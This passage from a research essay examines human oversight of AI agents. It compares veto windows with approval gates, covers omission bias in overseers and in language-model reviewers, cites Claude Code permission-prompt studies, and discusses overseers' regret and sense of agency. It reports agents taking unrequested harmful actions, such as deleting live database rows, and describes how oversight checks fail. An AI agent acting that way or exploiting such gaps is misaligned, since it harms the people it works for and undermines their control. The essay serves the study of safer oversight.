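In other studies, people also held the machine or its makers responsible. Participants in *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) considered AI systems acting as experts less responsible than human experts, but held the programmers and sellers partly responsible. *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,653 people in Germany about doctors who get advice from an AI, and found that respondents tended to hold the AI itself morally responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* concludes from earlier experiments that the evidence on whether people blame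 machines less than humans is mixed and seems to depend strongly on context.

One of Carro and Lagnado's experiments is a clear exception to the idea that blame falls on the nearest human. A user tells an AI to make money and leaves it unsupervised. The developer has skipped security tests that could have revealed the AI's ability to hack banks. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses. They gave the user lower ratings than participants did in the version without a developer, but their ratings of the AI were about the same.

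That user received no notice and had no button to press. The driver, the nurse on the loop and Dana all have a way to intervene, and other people know it. If people blame them for that reason, a company can turn an employee into a crumple zone by giving her a veto window, even one too short for anyone to read the list.

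## Whether a veto window lets more harm through

Dana's manager judges her silence only after the records are gone, but the outcome depends on whether she presses stop while the timer is running. How people judge others is a poor guide to what she will do, since the meta-analysis found a weaker omission effect for decisions than for judgments. A simple calculation shows how even a modest bias could change which actions an overseer lets through.

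### Two thresholds

Suppose an agent's action will do harm *H* with probability *p*, and blocking it loses useful work worth *C*. An unbiased overseer blocks the action if the expected harm, *pH*, exceeds *C*. If *H* is 100 and *C* is 10, she blocks any action with a risk above 10%, whichever design she works with.

Now suppose she has an omission bias, so she counts any harm she does by omission at only a fraction *w* of its real size.

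- In a veto window, letting the action run is the omission and stopping it is the commission. She compares *wpH* with *C*, and blocks the action only if *p* is above *C*/(*wH*).
- At an approval gate, approving is the commission and staying silent is the omission. She compares *pH* with *wC*, and approves the action only if *p* is below *wC*/*H*.

If *w* is 0.7, she blocks risks above 14.3% in the window and approves risks below 7% at the gate. She would therefore block a 10% risk at the gate but let it through in the window. The value 0.7 is illustrative, and the table shows the thresholds for some other values.

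| Weight on harm by omission (*w*) | At the gate, approves risks below | In the window, blocks risks above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 11.1% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 20% |

The 1991 experiment about the infected patient gives a rough idea of which values of *w* are realistic. Someone with a *w* of 0.7 would count a 20% risk from doing nothing as 14%, and so would refuse a treatment with a 15% risk. Participants preferred doing nothing in only 13% of such comparisons, so most of them had a weaker bias than that, if any. The average participant in the 1990 vaccination study accepted about 5 deaths from the vaccine to prevent 10 from the flu, as if *w* were 0.5, but Connolly and Reb criticised the way that study asked its question.

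The bias causes mistakes in both designs. If the risk is 12%, the overseer in the window accepts an expected harm of 12 to avoid a loss of 10. If the risk is 8%, the overseer at the gate accepts a loss of 10 to avoid an expected harm of 8. The window therefore lets more harm through than the gate, which blocks more useful work. An overseer with an action bias has a *w* above 1, which reverses the pattern.

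In the original deletion case, where a veto does no harm, both thresholds are zero and the bias makes no difference. Even if a veto takes down the order system, an overseer with a *w* of 0.7 who is certain of the loss will stay silent only if the afternoon's orders are worth more than 70% of the records' value. The bias is more likely to matter when she is unsure about the loss, perhaps because she vaguely remembers that somebody made a backup.

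The calculation leaves out the personal consequences of the choice for Dana. In the timer game, timeouts roughly doubled when a third player could punish the taker. An overseer who expects to regret a mistaken veto more than a failure to veto a harmful action has another reason to wait.

### Other causes of the same silence

If a company found that more harmful actions got through a window than a gate, omission bias would be only one possible reason. Another is that Dana may not read every notice. Suppose she opens 80% of them and judges those perfectly. The harmful actions in the other 20% would go ahead under the window, but at the gate they would wait for her and do no damage. This difference would appear even if her *w* were 1.

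The gate keeps this advantage only if she doesn't approve requests she hasn't read, and she may have a good reason to approve them. Suppose one request in a thousand would do a harm of 100 and the rest are harmless. Approving a request unread then has an expected harm of 0.1, while leaving it blocked means a loss of 10. If reading takes real effort, approving requests unread can be the sensible policy on average, and the gate then works almost like a standing permission.

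Researchers could rule out inattention by asking each overseer, before the timer starts, which listed folder holds the customer records, and counting only those who answer correctly. If these people still stop more deletions at the gate than in the window, unread notices can't be the reason. Researchers could also vary the length of the window, since extra time should help people who haven't finished reading but not people who have read the notice and would rather not act.

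Defaults can influence even people who have read everything, because they may take the default as a recommendation or think changing it isn't worth the trouble. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, describe an example from car insurance. Drivers in Pennsylvania had a full right to sue after an accident unless they gave it up for a cheaper policy, and 75% kept it. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay extra for the full right, only 20% chose it. These drivers weren't deciding whether to harm anyone, so leniency towards harmful omissions doesn't explain the gap.

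An experiment could separate the effect of the default from the effect of being able to allow a deletion by doing nothing. One version would have no timer. The screen would show "Run" and "Stop" with one already selected, and the overseer would have to click Confirm either way. If more deletions went through when "Run" was preselected than when "Stop" was, the default would be influencing people. If even more went through when the deletion ran automatically unless the overseer stopped it, the further increase would come from being able to allow it by doing nothing. The researchers could also tell people that a coin toss had picked the preselected answer, so that nobody took it as advice.

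*Status quo bias* is a preference for what already exists or what one has already chosen. Samuelson and Zeckhauser demonstrated it in 1988 with hypothetical choices, such as one between jobs at different colleges. In one version all the jobs were new offers, and in the other the person already held one of them. People chose an option most often when it was the status quo, less often when no option was, and least often when a different option was. The preference was stronger when there were more options.

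Xiao and colleagues repeated four of these scenarios in two experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans. They found strong support for the bias in the scenarios about dividing a budget, choosing investments and choosing a college job, but no substantial support in the one about the colour of a car.

Status quo bias and omission bias usually favour the same choice, but not in a veto window, where a change happens if the person does nothing. Status quo bias should make Dana more likely to stop the deletion, unless she thinks of the agent's regular clean-up as the status quo. Ritov and Baron's 1992 scenarios had the same structure, and participants still preferred not to act. Xiao and colleagues also cite Schweitzer (1994) as evidence that the two biases operate independently.

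Researchers could test whether overseers prefer the status quo or prefer not to act by giving them a veto window over two agents. The first agent is about to delete a folder that the company needs. The second is about to restore a folder of personal data that the company had to erase. An overseer who prefers the status quo will stop both agents, and one who prefers not to act will let both run. An overseer who cares only about the harm will also stop both, so the researchers would need a second pair of agents whose changes are harmless or useful.

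Knowing why an overseer didn't veto a harmful action would help a company choose a remedy. A longer window or a louder alert might help an overseer who hasn't read the notice, but would do little for one who has read it and doesn't want to be the person who intervenes.

### Consent and exception

Researchers in aviation call the approval gate "management by consent" and the veto window "management by exception". Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, summarise two studies by Ruff and colleagues in which one person supervised up to four drones. In the first, from 2002, people performed best and were most aware of the situation under management by consent. In the second, from 2004, management by consent no longer had this advantage.

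Cummings and Mitchell counted attacks on the wrong targets in their own experiment. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones in two thirty-minute sessions, one busy and one quiet. Three of them worked with a veto window. The computer armed and fired the weapons, but up to 30 seconds beforehand a box appeared that let the operator stop it. The other nine armed and fired the weapons themselves, with varying amounts of help in planning. Occasionally, a message cancelled a target. An operator who overlooked the message could still destroy the target, either by firing or by letting the computer fire.

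Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, report that each of the twelve operators had nominally three chances to wrongly destroy a target in the busy session and two in the quiet one. The operators wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busy session (about 19% of 36 chances) and one in the quiet session (about 4% of 24), though the real number of chances depended on where they had sent their drones.

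Operators with the veto window made more of these mistakes than the two groups with moderate or extensive planning help, but so did the group with the least help, who fired every weapon by hand. With three people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.878). The difference between the busy and quiet sessions was statistically significant (*p* = 0.034).

Cummings and Mitchell suspect that people with the veto window became complacent and let the computer fire without checking it against the latest orders. Complacency may explain those mistakes, but it can't explain the mistakes of people who fired by hand. Anyone who had missed the cancellation didn't know the strike would do harm, so these strikes are better evidence of overloaded attention than of omission bias. The experiment also had no real approval gate, where the computer would have prepared each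 shot and fired only after a person approved it.

People who used the veto window did best on several measures of performance, and their drones spent the least time waiting for attention. But Cummings and Mitchell doubt that it suits firing weapons, where one mistake can do so much harm, and think it may suit reconnaissance better. Mitchell and colleagues point to the US Army's Patriot missile system, which crews often ran at the veto level of automation. During the Iraq war, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people, though the accidents alone don't show that an approval gate would have prevented them.

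Approval gates also fail when the overseer doesn't notice the problem. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either an instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots often didn't notice, especially when they were short of time, and so didn't stop the automation. Among the automation's errors, they were most likely to miss those in which it did more than they expected. Dana faces the same kind of problem when an agent she expects to remove clutter also removes the only copy of something.

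A veto window adds a problem of timing. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied plans to let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths, with air traffic controllers managing only the exceptions. A controller who waits may get better evidence of whether two aircraft are in conflict, but has less time left to separate them. Dana has a similar choice in a veto window, because the timer keeps running while she phones a colleague to ask about a folder. At a gate, the records are safe while she waits for an answer.

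### What users of AI agents do

Users of Claude Code seem to approve many permission prompts by reflex, and an experiment suggests that they miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

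These figures suggest that a veto window could not do much worse than an approval gate. If nobody had pressed stop, a window would have let through all the dangerous commands, compared with the 86% that the testers approved. The gate could therefore have been at most 14 percentage points safer in that study, and only about 5 points safer after 50 prompts. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. The gate also regains its full advantage when the overseer is away, because it blocks the commands that a window would let through.

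People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, which is mildly reassuring about Devin and Jules, whose timers apply to plans. It doesn't show that they notice more dangers, because they may reject a plan just because they wanted something else.

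Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions manually and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that asking a person about every step is safest.

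Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without asking for approval more often, but also interrupt it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupt, where a turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it stops, rises from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

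Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would mean that people who stop approving each action don't necessarily stop supervising. However, many interruptions had nothing to do with preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

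Interrupting is also harder than using a veto window, because the agent gives no notice of what it is about to do and the user has to be watching at the right moment. This is easy enough in a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

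Anthropic found a similar pattern among agents that other organisations had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on complex ones. About 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. These estimates come from Claude, which classified nearly a million actions and could not always tell whether they were real or part of a test. If the 0.8% figure is roughly right, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would stop the agent about once in 125 actions, which might be rare enough for people to read what they approve.

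### Language models as reviewers

A language model that reviews actions for Dana may have an omission bias of its own, even though it won't get bored after fifty prompts. OMIT, a test that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, measures this bias with pairs of questions like those about the injured deer. Inaction can mean that the decision-maker does nothing to change the course of events or that the event in question doesn't happen, and OMIT distinguishes between the two.

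Doing nothing blocks a deletion at an approval gate but lets it proceed in a veto window. A reviewer that is merely cautious about deletions will refuse permission at the gate and press stop in the window, so the test doesn't count its caution as omission bias.

To find difficult cases, Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite 680 moral dilemmas as pairs. Another model answered each pair in the roles of five philosophers from different schools, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. The researchers kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least one philosopher consistently favoured the action and at least one consistently opposed it.

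The results can be used to calculate how many more actions a model would let through in a window than at a gate. When a model's answers are consistent, the outcome is the same in both designs. Answering "no" twice lets the action through only in the window, and answering "yes" twice lets it through only at the gate. The difference between the designs is therefore the rate of omission bias minus the rate of action bias. The table shows this difference for the eight models in the main test and for five that Lee and colleagues added.

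| Model | "No" both times (omission bias) | "Yes" both times (action bias) | Extra actions let through in a window (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the main eight | 30.0% | 6.2% | 23.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 17.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | −2.7 |

For most of the models, a veto window would let considerably more actions through. For Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o, the design makes little difference on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the main eight, would let about 16 points fewer actions through in a window because of its strong action bias. These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so not all of the extra actions are harmful. In the dilemmas that the researchers left out, omission bias averaged only 6% among the five added models.

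Larger models had less omission bias than smaller ones from the same family. The rate fell from 55% in the smaller Gemma model to 30% in the larger one, from 49% to 11% for Llama, and from 27% to 17% for Qwen. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, since models in the same family may also differ in training.

In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. Lee and colleagues object that the 2025 study used only 13 paired stories and a few families of models, and that the stories covered only conflicts between good consequences and moral rules. A model's age is a poor guide to its bias. The five added models averaged 17%, which might suggest that the bias is fading, but GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, had the lowest rate of all thirteen. OMIT has no human participants, so it can't show whether these models are more biased than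 an overseer like Dana.

A model's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Lee and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the eight main models. When the models had to think step by step before answering, omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, but action bias rose from 6% to 14%. On average, a veto window would then let through no more harm than a gate, although 28% of the answers still depended on the design. Stating a moral principle first also helped, bringing omission bias to 21% and action bias to 11%.

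Two sets of instructions made omission bias worse. Both had the models give a tentative answer first. When the models then made the best case against that answer and answered again, the rate of omission bias rose to 40%. When they instead imagined the same situation with the default reversed, it rose to 57%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that begins with a cautious "no" may use the rest of its reasoning to defend it.

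A company that relies on a language model to review its agent's actions could use the same paired questions as a safeguard. Before any action that is hard to undo, it would ask the model whether to approve the action and, in a separate conversation, whether to stop it. If the model answered yes to both questions or no to both, the agent would have to wait for Dana.

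## Regret and felt responsibility after staying silent

Dana may judge herself more or less harshly than her manager does. She may feel regret, wishing she had chosen differently, and she may also feel that she caused the loss. Psychologists have mostly studied these two feelings in separate experiments, few of which involved a machine.

### The two investors

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the classic experiment on regret in 1982. In it, Paul owns shares in company A, considers switching to company B and decides against it. George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Both then learn that they would be $1,200 better off with shares in company B. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) recount in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* that a large majority of participants thought George, who had acted, would feel more regret. Psychologists call this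 the *action effect*, and Feldman and colleagues list several recent replications.

Kahneman and Dale Miller explained the effect in 1986 with *norm theory*. A bad outcome hurts more when people can easily imagine things having gone differently, and they find it easier to imagine something normal in place of something unusual than the reverse. In one of their examples, two people have an accident while driving home, one on the usual route and the other on a new route chosen for the scenery. Most participants expected the second driver to feel worse, because that driver can easily think "if only I had gone the usual way". George is in the same position as the second driver if leaving one's shares alone is the normal thing to do.

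Feldman and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Miller never explained why inaction should be normal. Later research distinguishes what a person usually does, what the situation calls for and what other people do, and finds that each contributes separately to regret.

An overseer's routine and her duties can set different norms. If Dana has approved hundreds of harmless requests, clicking Approve is both an action and her routine, and refusing would have been unusual. But her job is to stop dangerous deletions, and she fails to do that whether she approves the deletion or lets the timer run out. Norm theory therefore gives only a weak reason to expect more regret in ending A than in ending B.

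### When the agent has already made a mistake

Zeelenberg and colleagues suspected that acting seems abnormal only when nothing calls for action. They told Dutch students about two football coaches whose teams had both lost their last match 4–0. One coach fielded three new players for the next match, the other changed nothing, and both teams lost again, 3–0. The students judged which coach would feel more regret. Other students read that both teams had won the previous match, or read nothing about it.

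Across three experiments with 390 students in total, 78% of students who knew nothing about the previous match expected Steenland, the coach who acted, to feel more regret than the coach who left his team alone. That share rose to 91% when students were told his team had won the previous match and fell to 31% when they were told it had lost. After a defeat, most students expected the coach who left his team alone to feel more regret.

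But the earlier defeat has to be informative. In another experiment, with 100 students, both coaches ran amateur teams. When the teams had lost to other amateurs, 38 of 50 students named the passive coach. When the teams had lost to top professionals, which is weak evidence of how good an amateur team is, the students split almost evenly (27 to 23).

Zeelenberg and colleagues think regret depends on how responsible someone seems. In one experiment, when a team had lost its previous match, students rated the passive coach as more responsible than the active one (5.2 against 3.2 out of 7) and more regretful (4.8 against 2.9). Responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because participants given no information about the previous match held the coaches equally responsible but still tended to expect more regret from the active one.

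Suppose Dana's agent deleted a folder last week that somebody needed, and she left its instructions unchanged. This week she lets the veto timer run out, and the agent deletes the customer records. She will probably regret this more than if the same thing had happened after she tightened the instructions, because then she would at least have tried to prevent it. The difference should be smaller if last week's mistake revealed little about the agent, for example because a colleague had mislabelled the folder.

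In the coaches' story, Straathof's "inaction" means sticking with a plan that has just failed, not keeping still. An overseer at an approval gate who keeps approving requests after a mistake is also sticking with a failed plan, even though she has to click each time. An earlier mistake should therefore increase regret in both endings A and B. If Dana remembers last week's folder and expects to regret another loss, she also has a reason to press stop when in doubt.

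An overseer's job may have a similar effect even if she has made no earlier mistake. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that firefighters who do nothing at a fire probably feel more regret than those who try and fail, because people expect firefighters to act. They didn't test this, but people expect an overseer to act too.

Regret is also easy to confuse with other feelings, such as disappointment. After an earlier defeat, 37 of 50 students thought the coach who had made changes would be more disappointed than the one who had not, apparently because the changes had raised his hopes. Their answers about regret were the opposite. A company that asked its overseers only how bad they felt could not tell regret from disappointment.

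These students were all predicting how someone else would feel. When researchers asked people about their own regrets from the past week, actions and inactions came up equally often, and another survey found that the two kinds of regret were equally intense. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest this is because people know the reasons for their own choices, whereas the stories give none. The action effect and its reversal may therefore both be weaker in an overseer who remembers why she stayed silent.

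### Regret in wrongdoers

When Jamison and colleagues repeated the tennis and accident stories, they also asked participants how much they agreed that "John regrets his behavior" or "Ellen regrets her behavior". They expected participants to attribute more regret to characters who spoke than to those who stayed silent (an action effect), but found a small difference in the opposite direction (*d* = 0.18 for John and 0.26 for Ellen). Only the result for Ellen was statistically significant.

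Jamison and colleagues offer two explanations for the regret result. Participants may have thought that John regretted not doing more to win, rather than regretting the harm. In the tennis story, John also seemed more regretful when Ivan won anyway than when the plan worked, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, people who condemn someone may also deny that the person feels remorse. Participants who rated a character as more immoral tended to see less regret, with correlations of about −0.25. Multiplying that by the difference in rated immorality between speaking and silence gives about 0.11. If the correlation is causal, harsher condemnation could account for roughly half of the regret result.

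On either explanation, the result has little bearing on Dana. The participants were judging how sorry a schemer was, not feeling regret themselves, and their average answers, 2.6 out of 7 for John and just under 3 for Ellen, show that they mostly thought the schemers weren't sorry. Dana didn't want to lose the records, so the investors and the coaches are better models for her regret than John is.

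A little evidence comes from people who used a real agent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files and send messages. The students were unhappy when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even if they rated the result a success, a reaction the paper calls "delegation regret". It was strongest when the agent emailed a professor. For that task, students' wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 out of 5, and trust fell to 3.10.

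"Regret" may be too specific a word, since none of the seven ratings after each task measured it. The students also had no veto countdown to miss. They objected to something the agent had done without their permission, which made it easier to resent the agent and harder to blame themselves than it would be for an overseer who could have stopped the action but missed the veto.

### The sense of agency

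The *sense of agency* is the feeling of having caused something through one's own behaviour. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate how strongly they felt they caused an event, or by using *temporal binding*, an illusion in which a deliberate act and its effect seem closer together in time than they were. In a typical temporal binding experiment, someone presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and either estimates the gap or reports the time of the tone from a fast-moving clock hand. Many researchers treat a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

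Temporal binding avoids the risk that people give the answer they think the researcher wants, but it is harder to interpret than the ratings because researchers dispute its meaning. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites newer studies that found just as much binding without any intended action.

Weller, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *Something from nothing*, measured the sense of agency for deliberate inaction. Their first experiment worked much like a veto window. An arrow showed whether a virtual pinball machine was about to launch a ball to the left or right. The ball went that way unless the participant pressed a key in time, which sent it the other way. The time limit was 1.5 seconds at first and then depended on how fast the participant usually responded. In some rounds participants chose freely, and in others a coloured signal told them whether to press.

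Afterwards they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the ball's movement, from 0 ("a little") to 100 ("a lot"). These are the averages for the 33 people in the analysis:

| | Free choice | Following the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the key | 76.5 | 46.8 |
| Didn't press the key | 57.7 | 17.9 |

People who chose not to press felt less like the cause than people who chose to press, but more like the cause than in rounds where the machine fired before they could act. When a signal told them not to press, they felt no more like the cause than in those rounds. Ratings of responsibility followed a similar pattern. Whether people had a choice affected their ratings even more than whether they pressed.

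In a second experiment, 34 people either pressed a key to produce one tone or waited for another. The illusion made the tone seem 73 milliseconds earlier after a keypress and 23 milliseconds earlier after a decision to wait. The effect of waiting is small but reliable. The ratings differed much more than in the pinball game. Compared with ratings for tones that participants couldn't control, they were 80.5 points higher after a keypress but only 16.5 points higher after waiting.

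In the last two experiments, participants started each round by moving the mouse pointer onto "keypress" or "no keypress" to declare whether they would press. This is a little like clicking "Let it run". Ratings after "no keypress" averaged 48.2 in one version and 37.9 in the other, compared with more than 72 for pressing. So declaring a decision not to act doesn't seem to make people feel much more like the cause. If the same holds for overseers, Dana might feel much as she would have if she had said nothing, even though outsiders might judge ending C about as harshly as ending A, as the study of the "Maintain Route" button suggests.

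Participants had nothing to regret in these games, since the ball only had to go left and right about equally often. Weller and colleagues expect people to feel more agency when a decision has moral weight, and they mention drivers who fail to take over from an automated car as a case where this could matter. But the studies they cite have conflicting results on whether bad outcomes strengthen or weaken the feeling of agency.

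### Supervising and instructing a computer

An overseer also shares the work with a machine, which may weaken her sense of agency further. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people supervise a simulated aircraft and steer it away from other traffic. The computer detected the conflict in all four conditions. In the first, the person chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. The computer took over one more step in each later condition. In the third, the person only pressed the button to carry out the computer's heading, which is close to an approval gate. In the fourth, the person just watched.

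Participants felt less like the cause of the result with each step the computer took over, and the delay between the manoeuvre and its result seemed longer to them. They felt less involved when the computer had already made the decision, even if they pressed the same button. This suggests that Dana would feel less responsible for approving the agent's list than for drawing one up herself.

The experiment didn't include a veto window, so people in the fourth condition had no way to stop the manoeuvre, and their low ratings were accurate. An overseer with a stop button would probably give ratings somewhere between those for pressing the button and those for just watching, but that is a guess.

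More automation doesn't always have this effect. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) describes a pointing task in which people felt more in control when a computer ignored their wrong commands. Other research suggests that help increases people's sense of agency by improving their performance, until the machine does more than about 90% of the work. In the paper's own experiment, people had a stronger sense of agency, as measured by temporal binding, when the system displayed its confidence in each choice. Dana might feel more involved if an agent told her how sure it was about each folder.

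Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied people who gave a computer an instruction that it carried out. Temporal binding indicated a sense of agency over the computer's first response, but not over the final outcome. When asked directly, however, participants judged that they had caused the outcome, as long as it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

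Approving a particular list of folders is a specific instruction with a meaningful outcome, so Dana might feel little responsibility when she clicks Approve but conclude on reflection that she caused the loss. A standing permission to tidy the drive is much less specific, and the person who gave it might not feel responsible even on reflection. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers prompt people to think about their responsibility rather than rely on their immediate feelings. They didn't study people who let a computer continue by saying nothing.

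### Feeling little and getting the blame

An overseer could feel only slightly responsible for a missed veto and still receive a lot of blame. The pinball players and the aircraft supervisors felt less like the cause when they did less themselves, but standby drivers who failed to correct a machine got blame ratings of about 70 out of 100.

This evidence is indirect because the blame ratings and the reported feelings came from different experiments with different scales. A 57.7 for moving a ball can't be compared with a 70 for killing a pedestrian. A direct test would let some participants oversee an agent that handles another player's money, show the record of each missed veto to other participants, and have both groups rate the overseer's responsibility on the same scale.

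The mismatch should be smaller in ending B than when the window is too short for a real choice. Dana reads the notice and decides to wait, so she will probably feel some responsibility, especially if the agent has made a mistake before. She may feel more when she learns what was in the folder, whereas the players in these experiments never found out that they had done any harm.

Dana's feelings before the timer runs out may matter more for the records than her feelings afterward. Vantrepotte and colleagues describe the sense of agency as an important source of motivation. If watching an AI agent work makes its actions feel like someone else's responsibility, she has one less reason to press stop, and any regret will come too late to help.
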